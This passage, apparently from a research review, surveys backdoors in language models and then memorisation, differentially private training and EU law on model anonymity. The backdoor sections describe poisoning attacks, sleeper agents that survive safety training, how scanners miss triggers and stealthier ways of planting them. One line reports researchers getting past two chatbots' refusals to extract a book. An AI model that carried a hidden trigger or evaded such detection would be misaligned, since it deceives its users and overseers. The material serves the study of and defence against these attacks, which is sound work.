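Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that produces gibberish because they could measure it without further training. A subtler backdoor, such as one that makes an agent take a harmful action in a particular situation, may need more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. They describe earlier evidence on persistence as inconclusive. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that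 backdoors can survive safety training, more often in larger models, but they did not plant theirs during the first stage. The experiment with 250 documents therefore shows that they can plant a simple backdoor in a raw model, but does not establish that the same number could plant one in a finished product.

### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

A defender who discovers a fixed trigger phrase can block it. An attacker would do better with a rule that yields endless new triggers and that nobody else can work out, like the digital signatures in the black-box theorem. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot install such a rule through the labels of training examples.

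Let V be the rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker supplies inputs that satisfy V with a malicious answer and other inputs with a normal one. These answers act as labels for V, and training receives no other information about it. If the attack works, the trained model misbehaves on *new* inputs that satisfy V and behaves normally on the rest, so anyone can predict V(x) by running the model on x and checking whether it misbehaves. Training followed by this check is therefore a learning algorithm for V, because it turns labelled examples into a program that predicts V on new inputs.

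So if no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, no efficient training procedure can install it this way. If training can install V, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it by running the same training. Keeping a key secret does not help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels. This argument does not apply to the white-box backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues, which leave the training data unchanged and are planted through the random numbers for the first layer.

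Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a sequence was a trigger if multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified new sequences under the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. For three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of word choice, the attacker's and defender's average accuracies were within two percentage points of each other.

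The attacker's models trained on the hard rule still classified their own training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy, which means they had memorised many of the triggers without learning the rule. An attacker willing to reuse those triggers would still have a backdoor.

The reconstruction half of the theorem also assumes that the defender has a good supply of triggers, which real defenders usually lack. A defender who knows what misbehaviour to look for can label any input by running the model on it, but random inputs almost never contain triggers. To measure how much this matters, Kaneko tested an existing search method on backdoors that require a set of phrases to appear together. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten it usually failed even with 10,000 examples. The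 theorem is also about reconstructing a rule, so it provides no way to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

### Searching a model for its trigger

One way to find a trigger is to exploit memorisation. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), from Microsoft, reports that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning examples, and that simple prompting often gets them to repeat one in full, including the trigger. Microsoft's scanner collects such text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and internal attention patterns. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed malicious output, a miss rate of 12%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five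 would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

The approach works much worse when the trigger is a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tried a publicly released scanner on 18 models that had learned biased behaviour from poisoned data without an explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, even though fragments of the biased content appeared in text from all 18. It also recovered nothing from two models whose explicit triggers worked every time.

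*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The defender can read the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three methods used the weights to search for a string that sets off the behaviour. They never recovered a planted trigger, and instead found *jailbreaks*, strings that get a model to misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

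Trying candidates one by one worked better. The planted trigger ranked first among about 24,000 candidate tokens in 14 of 28 settings, and in the top three in 17. The researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list, which is reasonable for a single-token trigger because a defender can try a model's whole vocabulary. But a defender could not try every five-token phrase, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 of them. Some models had also barely learned the backdoor, and some were so easy to jailbreak that random tokens worked as well as the trigger, which ranked 345th in one such case.

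| Test | Missed | What the defender had |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed malicious output (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*) | 5 of 41 models | The weights |
| Trying single tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | Trigger not ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | The weights, the behaviour and a list containing the trigger |
| Searching with the help of the weights (Hughes and colleagues) | Every planted trigger | The weights and the behaviour |
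| Released scanner, no explicit trigger (*Localize-and-Detect*) | 18 of 18 models | The weights |

Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find by accident than the attacker intended. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to drop its refusals when Joe Biden was mentioned, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behavior, in up to 97% of cases. A defender who tried the name of any prominent US politician would notice something wrong. Identifying this kind of trigger from the model's internals is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues did so for toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

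The miss rates in the table are for backdoors that researchers planted using known methods, and an attacker who expects a scanner can choose a stealthier method. Hughes and colleagues tried a method that penalises any change during training in how the model handles ordinary inputs. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest model, which the method ruined. Backdoors that switched off refusals mostly failed. The method requires control over training, so an outsider who can only publish web pages cannot use it.

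### Catching the trigger in use

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance may still recognise it when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. The attacker picks a function f from some class, and an input x\*, the trigger, is then drawn at random. The attacker must then produce a function f\* from the same class that gives a different answer from f at x\* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to tell which. The trigger has to be random because if the attacker could choose it, they could swap the roles of f and f\*, and no defence would work.

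With unlimited computing time, the defender can draw several small samples of inputs, label them with the function it received, and learn a new function from each sample. The samples rarely contain any altered inputs, so the new functions mostly behave like f. The defender rejects the input in question if most of the new functions disagree with the received function on it. This succeeds almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of yes and no. No defence can succeed almost always otherwise. A rarer backdoor is harder to find by testing but easier to catch in this game, because it forces the attacker to use a stranger function.

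With realistic computing time, whether a defence against backdoors exists depends on the class of models. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn also has an efficient defence. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn, and the defence is very simple for decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million goes through 30 questions or more. A backdoor that affects almost no inputs usually has to sit at the end of such a long chain, so the defender only needs to count the questions each input goes through.

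If one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, no efficient defence against backdoors works for the whole class of moderate-size circuits. General neural networks can imitate these circuits, so no efficient defence works for all such networks either. But Kaneko points out that this result assumes the attacker can write the function directly. An attacker who only poisons labels has to rely on training to find the function, and training finds only functions that an efficient algorithm can learn.

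In practice, defenders can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that predicted, with an AUROC above 99%, when sleeper agents would misbehave. More than 99% of the time, the probe rated a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. AUROC alone doesn't determine how many triggered inputs a probe will miss, because that also depends on how many false alarms the defender will accept. On a service with a billion requests a day, one false alarm per thousand requests would mean a million false alarms a day.

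*LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts containing a trigger the researchers already knew from other prompts almost perfectly, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The internal features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the model's behavior, but switching off certain other features could suppress the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Proving that backdoors cannot be detected does not prove that they cannot be removed. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* by comparing removal to handwashing, which people do without first checking for germs. Two of these researchers had also worked on the 2022 undetectability theorems.

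Suppose the correct output for an input x is always 3x + 2, and a backdoored model gives it everywhere except at x = 5, where it outputs 100. A user can find the correct output at 5 without knowing whether 5 is a trigger. They can query the model at 2 and 4, which gives 8 and 14, and extend the straight line through those two points to x = 5, which gives the correct value of 17.

For a function of many numbers, the method picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on nearly all inputs will usually be right at both. Repeating this and taking the median removes occasional bad results. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it only queries points close to the original input, where an attacker can corrupt every answer without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy.

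The proofs cover three classes of function:

- *Nearly linear functions.* Small errors in the model's answers grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the model's usual error must be about 2,000 times smaller than the error the user can accept.
- *Functions close to a polynomial of low degree.* The method needs more points on each line, and errors grow much faster. For degree 3 and 100 inputs, the factor is about 700 million, ignoring constants.
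- *"Fourier-heavy" functions of yes-or-no inputs.* These are weighted sums of parity checks, each of which asks whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes", and no weight in the sum is very small. They include shallow decision trees. A model that is accurate enough on average must contain the same parity checks, so the defender can find them by querying it and then estimate their weights from fresh data. The result is a complete new model that is practically independent of the attacker's choices.

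The guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the supplier, because the user can check the model's average accuracy on a random sample. It holds only if the right answers are close to one of these classes and the inputs are uniformly random. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because if the right answers follow no pattern, the user learns no more from querying the suspect model than from collecting fresh examples, and might as well train a new model. Language is far from meeting these conditions, since uniformly random text is gibberish and there is no reason to think that good answers to questions follow a low-degree polynomial.

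Removing backdoors from language models still relies on methods without proofs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that ordinary safety training is not dependable, but that training a model to behave well even when someone disturbs its internal activity improved removal in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that deleting half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. When they deleted 90% of a model, its knowledge score fell to the level of guessing, but backdoors that changed the model's tone succeeded more often than before. The researchers could measure these effects only because they knew the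 triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to check whether a removal has worked.

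## Whether an accurate model must memorise people's data

Models memorise some text about people, as well as poisoning examples. Two theorems suggest that on some kinds of data every sufficiently accurate learner has to memorise, so better training methods may not be able to prevent it without losing accuracy. Both theorems give a lower bound on memorisation for a given accuracy, under assumptions that web text only partly meets.

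### Why a learner has to store rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studies classifiers, which learn to attach labels to inputs. A training algorithm memorises an example's label to the extent that including the example makes the trained model more likely to get it right:

> memorisation = Pr[correct on the example, trained with it] − Pr[correct on the example, trained without it]

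A value near 1 means that the algorithm could hardly have worked out the label from the rest of the data.

Suppose a learner gets 1,000 labelled photographs of birds and must name the species in new ones. Common species account for 70% of all photographs. Another 20% show 200 uncommon species, each appearing in one photograph in a thousand. The last 10% show 100,000 oddities, such as particular hybrids, each appearing in one photograph in a million. On average, about 74 of the uncommon species and 100 of the oddities will appear exactly once in the training set.

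If one photograph is enough to recognise a species again, storing the name of one uncommon species raises accuracy on future photographs by 0.1 percentage points, and storing all 74 raises it by 7.4. Storing all 100 oddities adds only 0.01 points in total. The learner would do best to store only the 74, but it has seen each of the 174 just once and can't tell the uncommon species from the oddities. It has to store all 174 names or lose accuracy.

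Feldman's theorem makes this exact:

> expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ (tau) is the average frequency of a kind of example that has turned up exactly once, about 0.04% for the birds. If every kind were either common or extremely rare, τ would be close to zero and a learner could ignore one-off examples with almost no loss of accuracy. The loss is large when the data have a *long tail*, with many uncommon kinds that together make up a good share of the total. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten possible labels, the best learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these examples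 has a rate about 7 percentage points higher.

This conflicts with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the outcome of training. Suppose a model trained without a certain photograph would correctly name the species in it one time in a thousand. Training with the photograph can raise that chance by a factor of at most e^ε, ignoring δ. At ε = 2 the chance is at most 0.7%, so a private learner must lose nearly all of the 7.4 points. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, which puts the limit above 100% and so rules nothing out, but such a large ε also guarantees people very little privacy.

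Experiments on images support the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from the training data significantly lowered a model's accuracy. Feldman also cites a 2017 experiment in which private training reduced accuracy at reading house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. The examples that private models get wrong tend to be unusual, and accuracy falls most for groups of people with little data.

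### Storing details that do not matter

Feldman's theorem requires a model to memorise only labels, and memorising a label such as a bird's name is harmless. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that some tasks also require a learner to store irrelevant details of its examples.

In one task, each record is a string of d bits and belongs to one of many groups. Within a group, certain positions hold the same bit in every record, and the rest are random. The learner must assign new records to the right group. If it had a hundred records from a group, it could find the positions that always agree and keep only those. But when it has only one, it can't tell the fixed bits from the random ones, so discarding bits means losing useful ones too.

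For n records, the theorem states that every learner close enough to the best possible accuracy must satisfy

> I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

The left side measures how much someone who already knows P, the complete rule that generates the data, could learn about the training records X from the model M. This person already knows the general patterns, so anything they learn from the model is specific to those records. Ω(nd) means that this amount grows at least in proportion to n × d, the total size of the data. The result holds for any training algorithm and any type of model. Given enough data, a learner could sometimes reach the same accuracy with an exponentially smaller model.

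Brown and colleagues prove a similar result for predicting the next symbol of a sequence, a simplified version of what language models do. In that task, a learner whose accuracy is close to the best possible must store a sizeable share of its examples almost completely. The theorems do not establish that anyone could extract those examples with a realistic amount of computing, but the researchers did recover examples from small networks they had trained on artificial data.

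### How well web text fits the assumptions

Both theorems apply only to data in which many kinds of example occur only once, as they do in text. Private facts are an extreme case, since a person's phone number may appear on only one web page and nothing else in the training data would help a learner work it out.

The other main assumption, that examples of one kind reveal little about another, often fails for language. For example, a reader can tell from a sentence that an unfamiliar word in it is a surname. Brown and colleagues say that assuming their groups are independent is a significant simplification for language, but they expect a weaker theorem to hold without that assumption. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets.

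A rough calculation also suggests that the second theorem does not cover today's language models. Google trained Gemma 2, a model with 27 billion weights, on 13 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, it has room for about one bit per 30 tokens, far too little to store a substantial share of the text. Either most web text doesn't behave like the one-off records in the proof, or the model is well short of the best possible accuracy. In either case, the theorem does not imply that the model must memorise.

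The definition of accuracy matters too. The theorems measure accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data, so not knowing a stranger's phone number lowers a model's score. A developer may be happy to accept the lower score. But a learner that sees a fact only once cannot tell whether it is private, and a rule against storing one-off facts would also exclude obscure facts about chemistry.

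### How much people have extracted

The early evidence came from Carlini and colleagues, who extracted hundreds of training passages word for word from GPT-2 in 2021, and from Nasr and colleagues, who obtained training text from ChatGPT in 2023. Models memorise more when they are larger and when they are trained on a passage more often, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

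Recent measurements vary enormously, partly because researchers count different things.

| Models and text | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia (Cooper and colleagues) | The exact next 50 tokens | 0.74% of passages |
| Three open models given everyday sentences (Barmina and colleagues) | Any 50-token match with the training data | 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs |
| The same models given the openings of training documents (Barmina and colleagues) | Any 50-token match with the training data | 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs |
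| Llama 3.1 70B, *The Da Vinci Code* (Cooper and colleagues) | Exact 50-token passages, within 100,000 attempts each | 12.3% of the book |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first *Harry Potter* book (Ahmed and colleagues) | Long, nearly exact blocks | 95.8% of the book |
| GPT-4.1, the same book (Ahmed and colleagues) | Long, nearly exact blocks | 4.0% of the book |

Output that matches training text proves memorisation only if the model could not have guessed the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's public training data with 5,000 written after training ended. When a match required only 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but it also completed unseen passages at about a quarter of that rate. When a match required 50 tokens, it completed almost none of the unseen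 passages.

The same researchers found that a model can memorise far more than anyone could extract. Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than it gave any passage of a later book by the same author. But the probabilities were often tiny. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts to produce, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. They found practically no memorisation of another book, *Killer Instinct*.

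Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered 76.8% of the *Harry Potter* book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first refused, and the researchers had to get round their safeguards. But most of their experiments recovered 10% or less, even though they mostly chose books that Llama was already known to have memorised heavily.

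These results are poor evidence for the theorems, because famous books appear on the web many times and the theorems are about examples that appear once. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the complete training data of three open models for text the models had produced. When the models were given no prompt, most of the long matches were licences, code and templates, which also occur many times. A developer could remove much of this repetition without removing the rare examples.

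When Comma, one of the models, wrote without a prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained a 50-token passage that occurs only once in its training data. The search counted only exact copies, so some of these passages may have near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model won't memorise a passage that appears only once. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that failing to extract something from a model doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it.

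### Training with clipping and noise

Differentially private training gives a stronger assurance against memorisation than a record of failed extractions. At each training step, the usual method calculates a *gradient* for every text sequence in the batch, which is a list of the changes to the weights that would make the model fit that sequence better. *Clipping* scales down any gradient whose overall size exceeds a fixed limit, which restricts how much any one sequence can change the weights. The algorithm then adds up the gradients and adds random noise to the total for every weight. An observer of the finished model can't tell whether a slight shift in the weights came from one sequence or from the noise.

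Google used this method for VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with an ε of at most 2, and the model's settings show why private training is hard to scale. If the clipping limit is 1, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.61. Across VaultGemma's billion weights, the noise forms a vector of length 0.61 × √(10^9), or about 19,000. The clipped gradients from a batch of 1,000 sequences would add up to a vector of length at most 1,000, much smaller than the noise. Google's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. With a trillion weights, the same noise would have a length of about 610,000, which is more than the gradients from even those batches could reach if they all pointed in the same direction.

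Private training therefore favours small models and huge batches. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 778 million weights. They found that, for a given amount of computing, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Extra computing sometimes hardly helped unless they also had more data or accepted a larger ε.

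Private training can produce useful models even when the noise is larger than the signal. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) point this out in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, though they consider it inevitable that noise dominates in large models. The noise spreads in every direction, while the gradients lie mostly in a few. This is another reason to doubt that the bounds on private averaging carry over to a model's predictions.

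VaultGemma's scores give an idea of how much performance a model currently loses when it is trained to protect privacy. *VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
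| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The largest loss is on trivia, as the long-tail theory would predict, because many of the answers are rare facts. But VaultGemma also does 22 points worse at choosing how an everyday description continues, which should depend much less on rare facts. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe rather than from privacy.

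Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models tend to produce false statements where they lack information. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on Wikipedia articles that included recent AI topics. An automatic checker judged 37.7% of the ordinary version's claims about those topics correct, compared with 31.6% for a private version trained at ε = 8. GPT-J had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so training at ε = 8 produced no measurable improvement on those topics. Human checkers also found more unsupported claims in the output of a version trained at ε = 16 than in that of the ordinary version. In a separate experiment, a private model learned a fact only after it had recurred several times.

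No larger language model trained privately from scratch seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses it as the example of private pretraining, and Wang and colleagues tested their tuning method on models no larger than GPT-2. Developers can fine-tune larger models privately, but this does not protect people whose data the model memorised during pretraining.

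### Whom a passage is about

VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of text, not people, so the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence but can generally supply one that appears in many (*VaultGemma*). Google also split long documents and packed short ones together, so one article about Anna may count as several sequences, and one sequence may concern several people.

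A guarantee for Anna would compare training on all the data with training on everything except what concerns her. For phone messages, a developer can treat the contents of her account as the data that concern her, and Google recommends protecting whole users where the data clearly belong to them. Web pages aren't labelled with the people they concern. Anna may appear in her employer's newsletter, a neighbour's complaint and a court report, none of which she wrote. Software can search for her name, but it will confuse her with other people who share it. It will also miss descriptions such as "the dentist on Mill Road", and each missed passage weakens her guarantee by an unknown amount.

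Even with perfect labels, epsilons add up, so giving someone who appears in 1,000 sequences a total ε of 2 would require an ε of 0.002 for each sequence. A developer could instead limit how many passages about any one person enter the training data. But a strong guarantee for every person would also cover presidents and film stars, and a model that satisfied it could hardly identify them. To exempt public figures, someone would have to decide who counts as one and which facts about them are public. McKenna and colleagues avoid these questions by assuming in their experiments that each person contributes exactly one sequence.

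### What would settle whether the cost is unavoidable

Feldman proved that when data is long-tailed and a learner cannot infer the rare labels, strong privacy reduces accuracy whatever the training method. Nobody has calculated the minimum loss of accuracy for web text. VaultGemma's lower scores measure the loss from one method at one model size, and better methods might reduce it.

An experiment could separate the unavoidable loss of accuracy from the loss caused by the training method. Researchers would train two models on the same text, with the same design and amount of computing, but would train only one of them privately. They would then sort test questions by how many training documents contain the answer. If the private model did worse than the other only on facts found in one or two documents, the loss would be of the kind the theorem makes unavoidable at a small ε. If it also did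 worse on facts found in thousands of documents, that part of the loss would come from the method, since a guarantee for single sequences doesn't prevent a model from learning what thousands of them have in common.

A theorem could settle more than an experiment on one pair of models. It would have to account for the structure that different kinds of text share, and give the amount of accuracy lost at a given ε instead of a rate of growth. It would also have to separate the accuracy users want from accuracy on other people's private details. If most of the unavoidable loss were on private details, a developer could accept it without making the model less useful.

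## When a model counts as anonymous in law

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. If a model trained on personal data is anonymous, its developer can keep, sell or publish the weights without needing a legal basis, and nobody has a right to ask what the weights hold about them. Otherwise the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the weights much as it covers a customer database. The legal test for anonymity is looser than a mathematical guarantee, because it allows a small risk and covers only attacks that someone might realistically carry out. But the model has to meet it for every person in the training data.

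### Opinion 28/2024

The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Those authorities are supposed to take the utmost account of the opinion when they investigate a model. Ireland's authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data falls outside the definition of personal data "in all cases". The Board replied that such models "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous".

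As an answer to Ireland's question, this sentence means only that training doesn't make a model anonymous automatically, though out of context it could mean that no such model is ever anonymous. In its next sentence, the Board calls for a case-by-case assessment. It also discusses a developer who trains a model unlawfully and then anonymises it. If the developer can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, and the original breach should not affect that use. The Board would have no reason to discuss this case if anonymity were impossible.

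The Board does rule out anonymity for models designed to supply personal data from their training set. Examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice and a model meant to answer questions about particular people. For all others, the test is roughly this:

A model counts as anonymous in law only if, for every person whose data was used to train it, the likelihood is insignificant that anyone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it from the model's answers, using means reasonably likely to be used.

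Direct extraction means recovering the data from the model itself, with little or no use of its query interface. Obtaining data from the model's answers counts even if it happens by accident. A developer has to rule out both, so a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out phone numbers is not enough if someone with the weights could still recover them.

The test is structured like a guarantee, with a class of cases (every person), a class of adversaries and an allowed chance of failure. But the Board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and adversaries become more capable as techniques improve. To decide which means of attack are reasonably likely to be used, authorities look at the training data and method, who can access the model, what other information an attacker could find, the time and money required, and the available technology. Because nobody knows who will attack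 a public model or how, it needs to withstand more attacks than a model that only a company's employees can use.

### Which attacks count

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), open for comment until 30 October 2026, explain these terms further. Drawing on rulings of the EU Court of Justice, the EDPB treats the likelihood of identification as insignificant if identifying someone would be impossible, take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or require breaking the law.

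A developer can't rely on the law alone. The Board assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, for example because nobody enforces the prohibition or others have broken it in similar situations. A ban in a contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition, so a licence that forbids users from extracting personal data from an open-weight model does little on its own to support a claim that the model is anonymous. The Board also warns against arguing that nobody would want to identify the people concerned, since motives change and identification can happen by accident.

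Developers are also less able to argue that identifying people would be too expensive. According to the EDPB, most documented identification techniques already run on ordinary hardware in a reasonable time, and AI agents will probably make them cheaper. If the likelihood of identification stops being insignificant, data that was anonymous becomes personal again. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

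A claim of anonymity fails if even one person is identifiable. When a dataset mixes anonymous and personal data, the Board treats all of it as personal unless the holder handles the two parts separately. The Board doesn't explicitly apply this rule to weights, but nobody can separate the weights that concern Anna from the rest of the model. If Anna's data can be extracted, the GDPR would therefore apply to the whole model.

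### What a developer can offer as evidence

The opinion lists evidence that authorities may consider, none of which is conclusive by itself. A developer can show that it chose its sources carefully, filtered out irrelevant personal data before training, and used methods that reduce memorisation, such as differential privacy. It can also provide audits of its code and a theoretical analysis of why its measures should work.

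The opinion recommends recording who tested the model, when, how and with what results. The tests might include attempts to make the model repeat training text, to reconstruct records, and to find out whether a given person's data was used. The Board accepts that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It also suggests reporting the amount of training data per parameter, presumably because a model with fewer parameters per document can store less of each one. This ratio is weak evidence about whether the model has stored any one person's data, since a phone number takes up only a few bytes.

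In practice the burden of proof is on the developer. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule without extracting anyone's data. A developer whose only evidence is that it has never seen a leak is therefore poorly placed to show that its model is anonymous.

### Hamburg's argument from tokens

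In July 2024, five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. On this view, holding a model does not count as processing personal data, and nobody can demand access to their data in the model itself. Training on personal data still has to comply with the GDPR, as do a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

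Hamburg's argument starts from tokenization, which may split a name such as "Müller" into "Mü" and "ller". No single token identifies anyone, and the weights contain no list of names to look up, only information about how tokens tend to follow one another. Hamburg contrasted tokens with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the Court of Justice has treated as personal data in some circumstances because they point to a particular person or to something that person owns.

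The same reasoning would make a paper file anonymous, because no single letter in it identifies anyone. Information about a person lies in how the pieces are arranged, and the extraction experiments showed that a model can store an arrangement. The EDPB likewise says in its opinion that information can relate to a person even if it is encoded so that the connection isn't apparent, and that someone may be able to recover it from a model's parameters. The 2026 draft applies this to models in particular, treating them as data aggregated into correlations from which a prompt may still extract new information about an individual.

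Hamburg made other arguments that this objection does not refute. It argued that extraction attacks often take disproportionate effort, which would make them irrelevant under the Court's case law, and that a model may produce a true statement about someone by chance. Both arguments may be right about a given model, but they depend on evidence that has to be checked model by model, so they don't support the general conclusion that language models never contain personal data.

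### Telling memorisation from a good guess

The 2026 draft suggests how to treat chance and good guesses. Someone who learns that green is a popular colour may infer that Connor likes green. The inference is about Connor, but the statement that green is popular isn't, because the inference would work just as well if nobody had ever asked him. Similarly, a model that guesses a person's native language from their surname may be using only general knowledge.

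To test whether an inference about a person depends on that person's records, the EDPB suggests producing the data twice, once with the records and once without, and comparing what someone could infer from each version. The inference depends on the records if it works only when they are included. Differential privacy and Feldman's definition of memorisation are both based on the same comparison.

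Retraining a large model once for each person is not feasible. A developer can instead leave a group of people out of the training data and check whether the model performs better on the people who were included than on those left out. This gives an average for the group rather than a result for each person. The guarantee from private training applies to each unit of data, but to match the draft's definition of a record, that unit would have to be everything known to relate to one individual.

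Knowing that someone's data was used to train a model can also reveal something about them. The draft gives the example of a dataset about the members of a rowing club. Anyone who can tell that Alex was in the dataset learns that Alex belongs to the club. Learning that some page about Alex was in the training data reveals very little if the model was trained on much of the web. But if a model was fine-tuned on the records of an addiction clinic, learning that Alex's records were included would disclose a medical fact, even if the model never repeated a word of them.

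### Anonymous for one holder and personal for another

The Court of Justice ruled in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key to the codes. According to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the ruling means that replacing names with codes may, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data is not personal for that recipient.

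The SRB still lost on a related point. It had to tell the commenters who would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them.

This differs from earlier guidance. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* notes that the regulators' 2014 opinion stressed eliminating every means of identification, including by destroying the original identifiers. Under the new draft, the assessment starts with who the data is meant to be anonymous to. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* describes a case the draft does not address, in which a hospital removes the names from patients' genomes and sends the genomes to a research institute. The institute has no key linking them to names, but a relative's genetic data, held by neither organisation, might identify a patient.

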